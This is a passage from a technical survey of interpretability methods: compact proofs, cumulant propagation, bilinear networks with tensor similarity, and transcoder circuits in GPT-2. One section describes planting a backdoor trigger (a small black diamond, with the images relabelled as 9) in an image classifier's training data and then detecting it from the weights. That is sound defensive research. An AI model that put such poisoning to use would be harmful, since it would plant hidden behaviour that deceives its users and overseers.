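Depth also makes the matrix products longer. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head affects an induction head's attention score through a product of six matrices instead of four. The Topos Institute slides list suppressing an exponential in the number of layers as an open problem, with induction heads as a suggested test case. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors do not compound across layers. They worked only with one-layer models, so they did not measure how the bounds grow with depth.

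Gross suggests fine-tuning networks to shrink leftovers that do nothing. But some leftovers are side effects of circuits that are useful elsewhere, so training can't simply remove them. Superposition would produce many of these side effects, and bounding them takes a lot of computation. Proving that a particular set of random directions is almost perpendicular means comparing every pair, and Gross doesn't know of a much faster method.

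### Modular addition and group operations

Max-of-K models have no MLP, and Gross considers nonlinearities the hardest part of a network to compress. Earlier work ran into this difficulty with networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a readable algorithm in a one-layer transformer, but they did not explain how the MLP carried out its part of the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues described the MLP in a related network by listing its output for every input, which is no shorter than running the MLP on each one.

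Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained the MLP's mechanism in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. Its neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate that area. The curve repeats, and the integral covers one full repetition, so sliding the curve sideways doesn't change the area.

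This symmetry shortens the proof. Changing which answer someone checks has the same effect as sliding the curve, so the argument for one answer covers all of them. The remaining step is to show that the approximate integral is positive. Gross estimates that the number of operations for this part is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running every input takes roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 operations instead of 100 million.

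The bounds were still loose. Yip and colleagues knew where the rectangles were, but not why the overestimates and underestimates cancelled as well as they did. Even after explaining the MLP's mechanism, they were left with another cancellation that they could observe but could not prove without a lot of computation.

Gross then worked with Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori to apply the method to networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Successive teams had found one another's explanations of such networks incomplete. A similar symmetry shows why an idealised version of the network gives the right answer, and calculating how much error that version can tolerate takes very little compute. Showing that the trained weights are close enough to the ideal ones takes as much compute as running the network several times. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the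 proof deals with these error terms. The techniques for bounding them carried over unchanged from the max-of-K models, even though the explanations were different.

### Crosscoders and the assumption of linearity

At the time of the interview, Gross was also advising a project to build proofs from crosscoders. A crosscoder joins a token's residual-stream vectors from every layer into one long vector and learns to rebuild it from a few active features. The features therefore span all the layers, unlike features learned from each layer separately.

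The proof would first assume that the crosscoder is perfect and compute the network's prediction error from the crosscoder's features. It would then measure how far the features are from the true vectors at the first layer, and bound how much that difference could grow by the output. The plan is to do this once for each feature and add up the results, because doing it separately for every input would save no work. Adding the results is valid only if features combine linearly.

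They don't, as Gross acknowledges, so the proof would also have to bound the interactions between pairs of features. This takes about one run of the network per pair, and a crosscoder with 100,000 features has about 5 billion pairs. Gross conceded that the whole proof might take at least as much computation as running the network on every input. He also expected the bounds to be vacuous, meaning too weak to guarantee anything useful, because errors would grow too quickly through the network. Compounding errors are also a problem for the replacement models of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

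The project was four weeks old and had no results yet. Its more immediate aim was to find which features interact most, and so where the linear account fails. Gross did not expect proofs about today's large models to give useful bounds without retraining the models. He saw more hope for models that developers train specifically to be provable. He said that existing interpretability, judged strictly by compact proofs, does little better than brute force.

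### Estimating the average case

One response to these weak bounds is to estimate the typical total instead of guaranteeing a bound. In the example of 100 random signs, the variances add up to 100, so the typical size of the total is √100 = 10. This calculation assumes that the signs are unrelated, which a proof would have to establish. If the assumption is reasonable, 10 is more realistic than the worst case of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing their worst-case bounds in this way.

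The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea furthest. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC aims to estimate a network's average output by deduction from its weights, at least as accurately as by running random inputs for the same computing time. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is no longer than roughly the network's list of weights.

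ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An algorithm would take them as input, and they might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An explanation could therefore meet ARC's standard and still be far too large for a person to check.

The main method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of the neurons' activity from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are closely related to moments, such as the average of a squared or cubed quantity. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian (a bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

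Matrix multiplication changes cumulants in an exactly predictable way, but nonlinear functions require approximation. If a ReLU neuron's input follows a standard Gaussian distribution, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The output is also skewed, because it is never negative. A method that tracks only means and covariances discards this skew and treats the next layer's inputs as Gaussian again, while a method that also tracks third-order cumulants keeps some information about it.

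Accuracy takes a lot of computation, because a layer with *n* neurons has *n*ᴷ cumulants of order *K*. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 covariances, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting duplicates. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that carrying them through *L* layers takes about *L* × *n*ᴷ⁺¹ operations. From the third order upwards, a compressed representation reduces the number of operations by a factor of about *n*, but that number then grows with the square of the depth.

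The computation required therefore grows modestly with depth, unlike a list of paths, but accuracy suffers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. If so, going from four layers to eight while tracking fourth-order cumulants makes this limit 16 times larger.

Simply dropping the higher orders doesn't work because some discarded terms stay large however wide the network is. For example, a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, is not small even though its covariance with another neuron usually is. Wu and colleagues handle such repeated terms more accurately, and when *K* is odd they also track one extra total from the next order. When they removed these two corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

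### Random and trained networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. At a width of 256 with two hidden layers, the improved versions were about 1,000 times better than random sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, they were between 10 and 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

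For networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. They don't know whether anything similar is possible as depth increases without limit.

The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples. That many samples would usually not include a single such event. ARC wants to use these estimates to help prevent catastrophic behaviour that is too rare for ordinary testing to find. It has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random MLPs.

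Random networks are an easy case in one important respect, because training has not built any algorithm into them. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small MLP to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the network's weights were no longer random once training began.

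ARC had already begun studying trained weights in 2025, using two-layer MLPs in which only the second layer is trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because trained weights can combine the neurons so that the largest cumulants are high-order, and the method discards those. ARC's alternative approximates the network with a polynomial and includes the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The average output then depends on an infinite sum of combinations of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

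For deeper trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. Gross independently favours a similar division, with proofs for the structured parts and statistical estimates for the rest. Both approaches would still require someone to find the structure first.

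## Networks of bilinear layers: decomposing all the layers together

Path expansion stops at the first nonlinear layer. One response is to build networks whose nonlinearity multiplies numbers together instead of setting negative ones to zero. Each layer is then a polynomial, and so is any stack of layers. The polynomial for a whole stack is far larger than any list of paths, but we can use linear algebra to calculate with it without writing it out.

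### Products instead of cut-offs

When a ReLU neuron receives 3 and −2, its output of 1 can't be divided between the two signals. A neuron that squares its input also outputs 1, because (3 − 2)² = 1, but this output splits exactly into 9 from the first signal times itself, 4 from the second times itself, and −12 from the interaction between them. A third signal would add new terms and leave these unchanged.

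For a neuron with weights *a*, the general formula is

(a·x)² = xᵀ(aaᵀ)x = Σ aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The matrix aaᵀ lists how strongly each pair interacts, and adding up the interactions gives the exact output.

A bilinear layer generalises this by multiplying two different weighted sums. It computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices L and R each produce a list of weighted sums, the layer multiplies the two lists, and D mixes the products into outputs. Output *k* is

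Σ Bₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ.

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, which is an array with three indices. For each output *k*, they form a matrix of interactions between pairs of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the average of Bₖᵢⱼ and Bₖⱼᵢ affects the result, so replacing both with their average makes each interaction matrix symmetric without changing the layer's output. Appending a constant 1 to the input vector lets the layer also compute linear terms, as products of an input with 1.

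A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so each output can be written as a weighted sum of squares, λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used this to interpret one-layer image classifiers from their weights alone. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its top bar at different heights, and the next two detect its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors hardly changed the accuracy.

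The analysis of a one-layer digit classifier can start from its outputs, because each one stands for a digit. The outputs of a middle layer in a deep network have no such labels. For a six-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues therefore took the directions to analyze from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large dictionary. One feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation when the rest of the context is negative. Two eigenvectors approximate its activity with a correlation of 0.66. This explains how one layer builds the feature, but the dictionary is learned from sample texts, and each layer still needs its own dictionary.

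### The degree doubles with each layer

A product can fold an interval much as the tent map does. The function 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives 16x − 80x² + 128x³ − 64x⁴. Applying it ten times gives a polynomial of degree 1,024, although "apply 4x(1 − x) ten times" is still a short description of the same function.

Each bilinear layer can double the degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. With many inputs, the number of terms grows much faster than the degree. For a network of width 256 with an added constant, a tensor that lists every interaction needs 257^(2^L) entries.

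| Layers | Highest degree | Entries in the full tensor, per output | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66,049 | 131,584 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 263,168 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 394,752 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 789,504 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10⁹⁸⁷¹ | 1,579,008 |

The last column assumes two matrices per layer, because a stack can absorb each D into the layer above. Many tensor entries are duplicates, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Even so, a polynomial of degree 8 in 256 variables has about 5 × 10¹⁴ distinct terms, so the three-layer tensor is too large for anyone to store or read.

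Nobody needs to write out the full array, because the layers' weights already determine every entry. A tensor network stores a very large array as many small arrays, with a graph that shows how to combine them. For three bilinear layers, the graph is a tree. The third layer takes two inputs, each from a copy of the second layer. Those two copies take four inputs from four copies of the first layer, which take eight copies of the original input. All copies of a layer contain the same numbers, so the computer stores each layer once.

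This structure also makes some calculations on the full tensor fast. For a simple example, suppose every entry is a product of eight numbers, each chosen from the same list of 257. The sum of the squares of all 1.9 × 10¹⁹ entries then equals the sum of the 257 squares, raised to the eighth power, so we don't have to add the entries' squares one by one. A bilinear network's tensor is less regular than this, but we can still compute its overall size in a similar way, by carrying a small matrix of partial sums from layer to layer.

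### Ranking directions by their effect on the whole network

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, call a stack of bilinear layers a χ-net ("chi-net"). Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), finds the most important directions at every connection between layers.

The usual tool for a single matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by strength. Applied to one layer of a network, SVD finds the directions that are strong in that layer. ODT instead ranks directions by how much they contribute to the full tensor from input to output:

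1. **Orthogonalise, from the input upwards.** Flatten the layer's tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. Factor this matrix into R times Q, where R is a small square matrix and the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Keep Q as the new layer, and multiply R into both inputs of the next layer. Repeat until only the final matrix, which produces the network's outputs, is left. The network still computes the same function, but all differences in scale have moved into that final matrix.
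2. **Diagonalise, from the output downwards.** At each connection, compute the Gram matrix. Its entries are the inner products between the parts of the full tensor that pass through each pair of directions. Computing it directly would mean multiplying the enormous tensor by itself. After step 1, however, everything below the connection cancels, because Q times its own transpose is the identity matrix. The layers above enter only through the Gram matrix from the connection just above. The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix are the directions to keep or discard, and the eigenvalues rank them.
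3. **Truncate.** Keep the strongest directions at each connection and remove the rest from the layers on either side, which makes both layers smaller.

The tree for a three-layer network has 15 connections, but it needs only four Gram matrices because the copies of each layer are identical. The running time is of order L·h⁴ for L layers of width *h*, so it grows linearly with depth. Memory is the tighter limit because the method stores tensors with about h³ entries, which is 17 million at a width of 256 and 69 billion at a width of 4,096.

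ODT also guarantees that the truncated tensor stays within a fraction ε of the original if it discards at most ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of each Gram matrix's squared size, where L is the number of layers. The denominator is the number of connections in the tree, which roughly doubles with each layer. For an error of 1%, the limit at each connection is about 7 parts in a million with three layers, 5 parts in 100 million with ten, and 5 parts in 100 trillion with thirty.

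The error bound therefore still grows exponentially with depth, although the running time does not. The bound covers the worst case, so real errors may be much smaller. It also applies only to the tensor's entries, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work.

### A three-layer classifier of house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. The network turns each greyscale image into 256 numbers, passes them through three bilinear layers, and outputs a score for each digit. It reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth and 23% for a purely linear model.

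They could remove about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They then compared ODT with SVD applied to each layer separately. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each connection, where weak directions add little to the count.

| Connection | Each layer decomposed alone | All layers decomposed together |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
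| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Across the four connections, the layers have 579 effective dimensions when decomposed separately and about 24 when decomposed together. For example, a layer might write 100 equally strong directions, of which the next layer reads only two. Nothing in the first layer distinguishes those two from the rest, so a perfect description of that layer alone would have to cover all 100, even though 98 of them never affect the output.

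Joining the layers made the description larger in the attention-only transformers, but here it makes it more than 20 times smaller, because knowing the later layers lets us leave parts of the earlier ones out of the description. This is direct evidence that descriptions of separate layers can fail to add up because they describe the wrong things, and not only because of the number of combinations.

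This example is easy, though, because the trained network is roughly two linear layers followed by a quadratic one, and it makes little use of the degree-8 terms available to it. An effective dimension below 2 would mean that a layer is entirely linear, with every input multiplied only by the constant, and the first two connections are close to this. Interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the size of the first two layers. With the constant excluded, each connection has about 14 effective dimensions, which is still few.

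The task may not need much depth. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues' one-layer network reached 83.8%, only 1.6 percentage points below their three-layer one, even though *Deep Interpretable Models*, their summary of the work, says that single-layer models can't solve this dataset. The result therefore doesn't show how far ODT would shrink a network that relies on interactions across many layers.

The near-linearity made this network unusually easy to interpret. Dooms and colleagues traced the strongest eigenvector for each digit from the third layer back through the two almost linear layers to the pixels. The resulting images look like typical digits. Weaker eigenvectors pick out single strokes. For example, one that counts against a 5 detects a stroke that would close the top of the 5 and turn it into a 9.

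These features can also explain individual predictions. In one image of a 3 that resembles a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect belongs to the digit 9, but many features with small negative effects lower the score for 9 to just below the score for 3. Someone who looked only at the strongest features would wrongly expect the model to predict 9.

For this small network, the decomposition comes close to an end-to-end account. It runs from pixels to digit scores, keeps the network's own layers, doesn't depend on a sample of images, and has a measured accuracy after truncation. But the evidence that people can use it is mostly visual, and the third layer still combines its inputs densely.

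### Comparing two networks without running them

Calculations on the full tensor can also show whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing their weights directly is unreliable because reordering the neurons, doubling L while halving D, or swapping L and R changes the matrices but not the function. Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but the result depends on the inputs chosen.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose tensor similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two networks' full tensors. A score of 1 means that the tensors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. To calculate the inner product of networks A and B, start with the identity matrix as G. Then, for each layer in turn, replace G with

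D_A[(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)]D_Bᵀ.

Each entry of the new G measures how closely one of A's outputs at that layer matches one of B's. The formula has two terms because L and R are interchangeable. After the last layer, G's diagonal entries sum to the inner product. Repeating the calculation for A with itself and B with itself gives the two lengths needed for the cosine. The number of steps is proportional to depth.

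If two networks score 1, they compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. The converse holds for single-layer networks, but deeper networks that compute the same function can score below 1. Accounting for every reordering of the inputs would require writing out the full tensor, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues account only for reorderings within each layer.

For example, one two-layer network might compute x₁²x₂² by squaring each input and multiplying the squares, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and squares the product. They compute the same function, but the recursion gives them a score of 0 because nothing in one network's first layer matches anything in the other's. This is arguably an advantage when checking mechanistic faithfulness, since the networks use different intermediate steps. But a low score doesn't prove that two networks behave differently.

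### What tensor similarity detected

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network on house-number digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After adding 9, they removed it from the training data and later put it back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9 from those without it. When they compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the network after 9 was removed resembled the networks trained before 9 was added. Comparing outputs or weight matrices gave much weaker signals.

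The second test used addition modulo 113, a task on which networks first memorise the training examples and only later find a general method, a pattern known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had become perfect, which an accuracy curve could not show. The frequencies the network used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

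The third test involved a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. The researchers put a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled them all as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They used each similarity measure to compare saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods.

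| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best for someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity detected a change without knowledge of the trigger, but it required versions of the network from before the attack. It showed that something about the digit 9 had changed, but did not identify the black diamond as the trigger.

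The last test was the only one with more than one layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model on The Pile, a large text dataset. The model multiplies two sets of attention scores instead of using softmax, so each layer is a polynomial of degree 5 and the whole model is a polynomial of degree 25. It has only 2.9 million parameters, and almost three quarters of them convert tokens into vectors or vectors into predictions.

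Across 101 saved versions of the model, tensor similarity showed distinct phases of training with sharp transitions between them. The other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers did not work out what the model learned in each phase.

### Similar on which inputs?

Tensor similarity requires no data, but it doesn't weight all inputs equally. In its main version, the inner product of two tensors equals the average agreement between the networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Real images and texts occupy a small and unusual part of the input space. Averaging over Gaussian inputs helps with finding backdoors, since a trigger may lie outside the normal data, but it is less helpful for checking whether two networks behave alike in practice.

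Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. The fourth number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had no effect on the answer but still affected the similarity score.

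The test is weaker than eight successes out of nine suggests. Without a constant input, a single bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it can't learn this task from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. On the six symmetric distributions, accuracy never rose much above 50%. The networks learned the task well on only three distributions, and the one failure was among those three. Language data may be more like the distribution that failed than like a Gaussian, since many possible combinations also don't occur in a language model's inputs.

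### What the architecture costs

Most deployed language models don't use bilinear layers. Many use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two lists before multiplying them, so the whole network is no longer a polynomial. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that gated layers like this are still the default, and that a bilinear model generally has to be trained from scratch. To make the whole network a polynomial, softmax attention and the normalisation of each token's vector also have to change. The house-number network, for instance, normalises by dividing by an average that becomes a fixed number after training.

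Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only modestly so far. In the house-number networks, they trailed ReLU by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth from one to four layers. In language models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear version. With equal training time, the two versions had almost identical losses, at 1.336 and 1.337. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks gain from additional passes over the same data while χ-nets sometimes don't, so the gap may matter more when data is scarce.

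Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, by gradually removing the extra nonlinearity from its MLP layers while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than in a version trained further without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the converted model kept its ordinary attention layers, so it was not a tensor network from input to output.

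Tensor transformers replace the attention layers as well. The largest trained from scratch so far have about 500 million parameters. At that size, the tensor version needed about 4% more training batches than a standard one to reach the same loss, though it also had about 10% more parameters. Smaller versions did considerably worse. Tarasov and colleagues say current production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, so a large range of sizes is still untested.

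Standard transformers also have a tensor form, but it is more limited than that of a bilinear network, whose tensor is the same for all inputs. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an entire transformer, including its MLP and normalisation layers, as a single tensor that acts linearly on the input. The entries of that tensor depend on the input, so each text requires a new one, just as freezing the attention patterns gave a linear function for only one text.

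*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead fits quadratic features to the internal activity of ordinary language models. A quadratic feature can pick out a curved surface or a cluster that no single direction captures. Adding two quadratic features gives another quadratic feature, so how they combine is explicit. These features describe the model's internal activity, but the layers that produce it keep their original nonlinearities.

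### Computing with a network and understanding it

A computer can calculate exact properties of a tensor with 10¹⁹ entries, but a person still needs a description short enough to follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) divides the length of a description into the length needed to describe the parts and the length needed to describe how they connect. Splitting a part into simpler ones shortens the description of the parts but lengthens the description of their connections. If the diagram of connections becomes exponentially large, a reader can no longer put the parts back together, however simple each one is. The paper also argues that layers may be the wrong parts to use, because one layer can do the work of several and a mechanism can span many layers.

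ODT reduces the number of directions, but the remaining directions can still have many connections. With 14 directions, each output of a layer can depend on 105 different pairs, counting each direction paired with itself. With 1,000 directions, there are about 500,000 pairs for each output and 500 million for a layer with 1,000 outputs. In the house-number network, most interactions in the first two layers were close to zero, but the algorithm ranks directions by strength and isn't designed to keep the number of connections low.

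Superposition is another problem, because it relies on overlapping directions, while ODT and the eigenvector method produce only perpendicular ones. A classifier for ten digits with about 14 effective dimensions may not need superposition, but a language model probably does. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their eigenvectors may not each have a single meaning, and suggest decomposing the tensor into features that don't have to be perpendicular.

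Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to involve complex interactions across layers that will be harder to interpret as a whole. Later experience supports this, as researchers working on tensor transformers still can't explain one the size of GPT-2 small, even though its polynomial form lets them use exact tools that don't work on a standard transformer.

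## GPT-2: joining transcoders fitted one layer at a time

Bilinear networks mostly have to be trained from scratch. For an existing language model, another option is to keep the trained network and fit a more readable substitute to each MLP layer. In 2024 two groups did this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with about 120 million parameters. Their substitutes give each pair of features a fixed connection, which earlier methods could not do. But both groups fitted each substitute separately, and joining twelve of them introduces new problems.

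### Features without connections

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activity **x** as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature responds to x. The feature's decoder, a column of W_dec, is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ, where the second term pushes most activations to zero.

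SAE features describe what a layer's activity contains, but not how the network computed it. Suppose we train one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. In GPT-2 small, the layer has 3,072 neurons, and an input feature typically affects many of them. Each neuron's response to one signal depends on what else it receives, so the connection between an input feature and an output feature differs from one input to the next.

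A researcher can measure the connection between two features on one text, but the result may not generalise. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imagine finding that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The researcher still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but hides what happened on each one. Tracing the connection through every neuron makes the circuit too large to use.

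### A sparse substitute for the MLP

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so its training loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λΣzᵢ.

The transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. It is much wider than the original, with 24,576 features instead of 3,072 neurons, but only a few features are active on any token. It still contains a ReLU, but the ReLU acts on each feature separately, so features do not connect to one another through a dense layer of neurons.

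Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE on one layer of Pythia-410M, another language model, and found that using the transcoder sacrificed little. They inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which method each came from, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. With similar numbers of active features, the model's loss was 3.35 with the transcoder inserted and 3.36 with the SAE.

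The connections follow from the residual stream. A later feature with encoder **e** computes e·x, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Its input x is a sum of everything earlier layers wrote, including each earlier feature's decoder **d** multiplied by that feature's activation z. Ignoring the normalisation step, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant, the earlier feature's direct contribution is

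z × (d·e).

The activation z depends on the text. The dot product d·e is a virtual weight, and it depends only on the two transcoders.

For example, let feature A in an early layer have decoder (0.6, 0.8), and feature B in a later layer have encoder (2, 1). The virtual weight from A to B is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

| Text | Activation of A | A's contribution to B | Everything else, including the bias | Activation of B |
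|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | −8 | 0 |

The virtual weight from A to B is 2 in every row, but A has no effect on B in the third text because other features keep B below zero. A fixed connection gives the strength of one feature's influence on another, but predicting the outcome also requires knowing the influence of the other features.

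Connections through an attention head work similarly. The fixed part is the earlier decoder multiplied by the head's OV matrix and the later encoder, and the varying part is the activation times the attention weight. As in path expansion, Dunefsky and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and don't explain them.

Listing direct connections instead of paths still leaves about 40 billion virtual weights between twelve transcoders with 24,576 features each, even without counting attention heads. Some of these are interference weights, which exist only because features share dimensions. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore start from one feature on one text, use a greedy backward search like the one in *Observable Propagation*, and merge the paths it keeps into a graph.

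To test whether such graphs are informative, they tried to work out what randomly chosen features do without reading any text that activates them. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### The "greater-than" circuit

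GPT-2 small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to a circuit in which MLP layer 10 (counting from 0) is important. That layer's neurons together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues approached the same task in three steps:

1. They ran the backward search on a single prompt. It led from the output to features in MLP layer 10, and from there through one attention head in layer 9, in agreement with the earlier account.
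2. They ran all 100 prompts from 1700 to 1799 and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the strongest inputs through that head came from layer-0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. The virtual weights alone also pointed to two-digit numbers, although these make up only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.
3. They computed how each layer-10 feature changes the score of every possible final year. The three that varied most respond to particular ranges of starting years and favour the years that follow.

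In this account, a two-digit number activates features in layer 0, an attention head carries information about the number to the last token, and a few features in layer 10 use it to raise the probability of later years.

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much they varied across the prompts, kept the top *k* in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. They scored each version by the probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all years about equally. They suggest that this may be why it does harm. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original MLP.

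The circuit runs from input to output, but only for one sentence template, and it doesn't explain why the attention head attends to the starting year. The comparison with neurons also tests only one layer and leaves the rest of GPT-2 intact.

Goodfire's later *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, and got less tidy results. One of the most influential features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when that year was 90. Another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of five. The researchers chose these features from a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and suggest that averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

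### Brackets and induction heads in terms of features

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed transcoders for GPT-2 small in parallel. They added SAEs for the word embeddings and attention outputs, so that everything written to the residual stream, apart from token positions, splits into features plus an error term. When attention patterns are held fixed, every connection in the graph is linear, and the only nonlinearity is the ReLU inside each feature.

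The pruning method works backwards from an output and stops at any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold. Earlier features then get no credit for effects that pass through a feature missing from the final circuit. On 20 prompts from the indirect object identification task, pruning during the calculation recovered more of the model's output than pruning afterwards.

One small circuit tracks whether a token is inside square brackets. A feature for "[" raises the in-bracket feature, and a feature for "]" lowers it, both mainly through the same attention head. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening brackets contribute 314% of the in-bracket feature's final activation at "3", and negative contributions, mostly from the closing bracket, cancel the excess. Showing only the largest positive connection would therefore be misleading.

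Ge and colleagues also went beyond frozen attention by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. In a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, an induction head in layer 5 helps predict the second "M". The largest contributions to its attention score come from pairing a feature for "Web" with a feature at the first "M" that indicates that the previous token was "Web". One feature for "M" supplies 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", and seven others supply another 33%. The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so this method works best for one attention score at a time.

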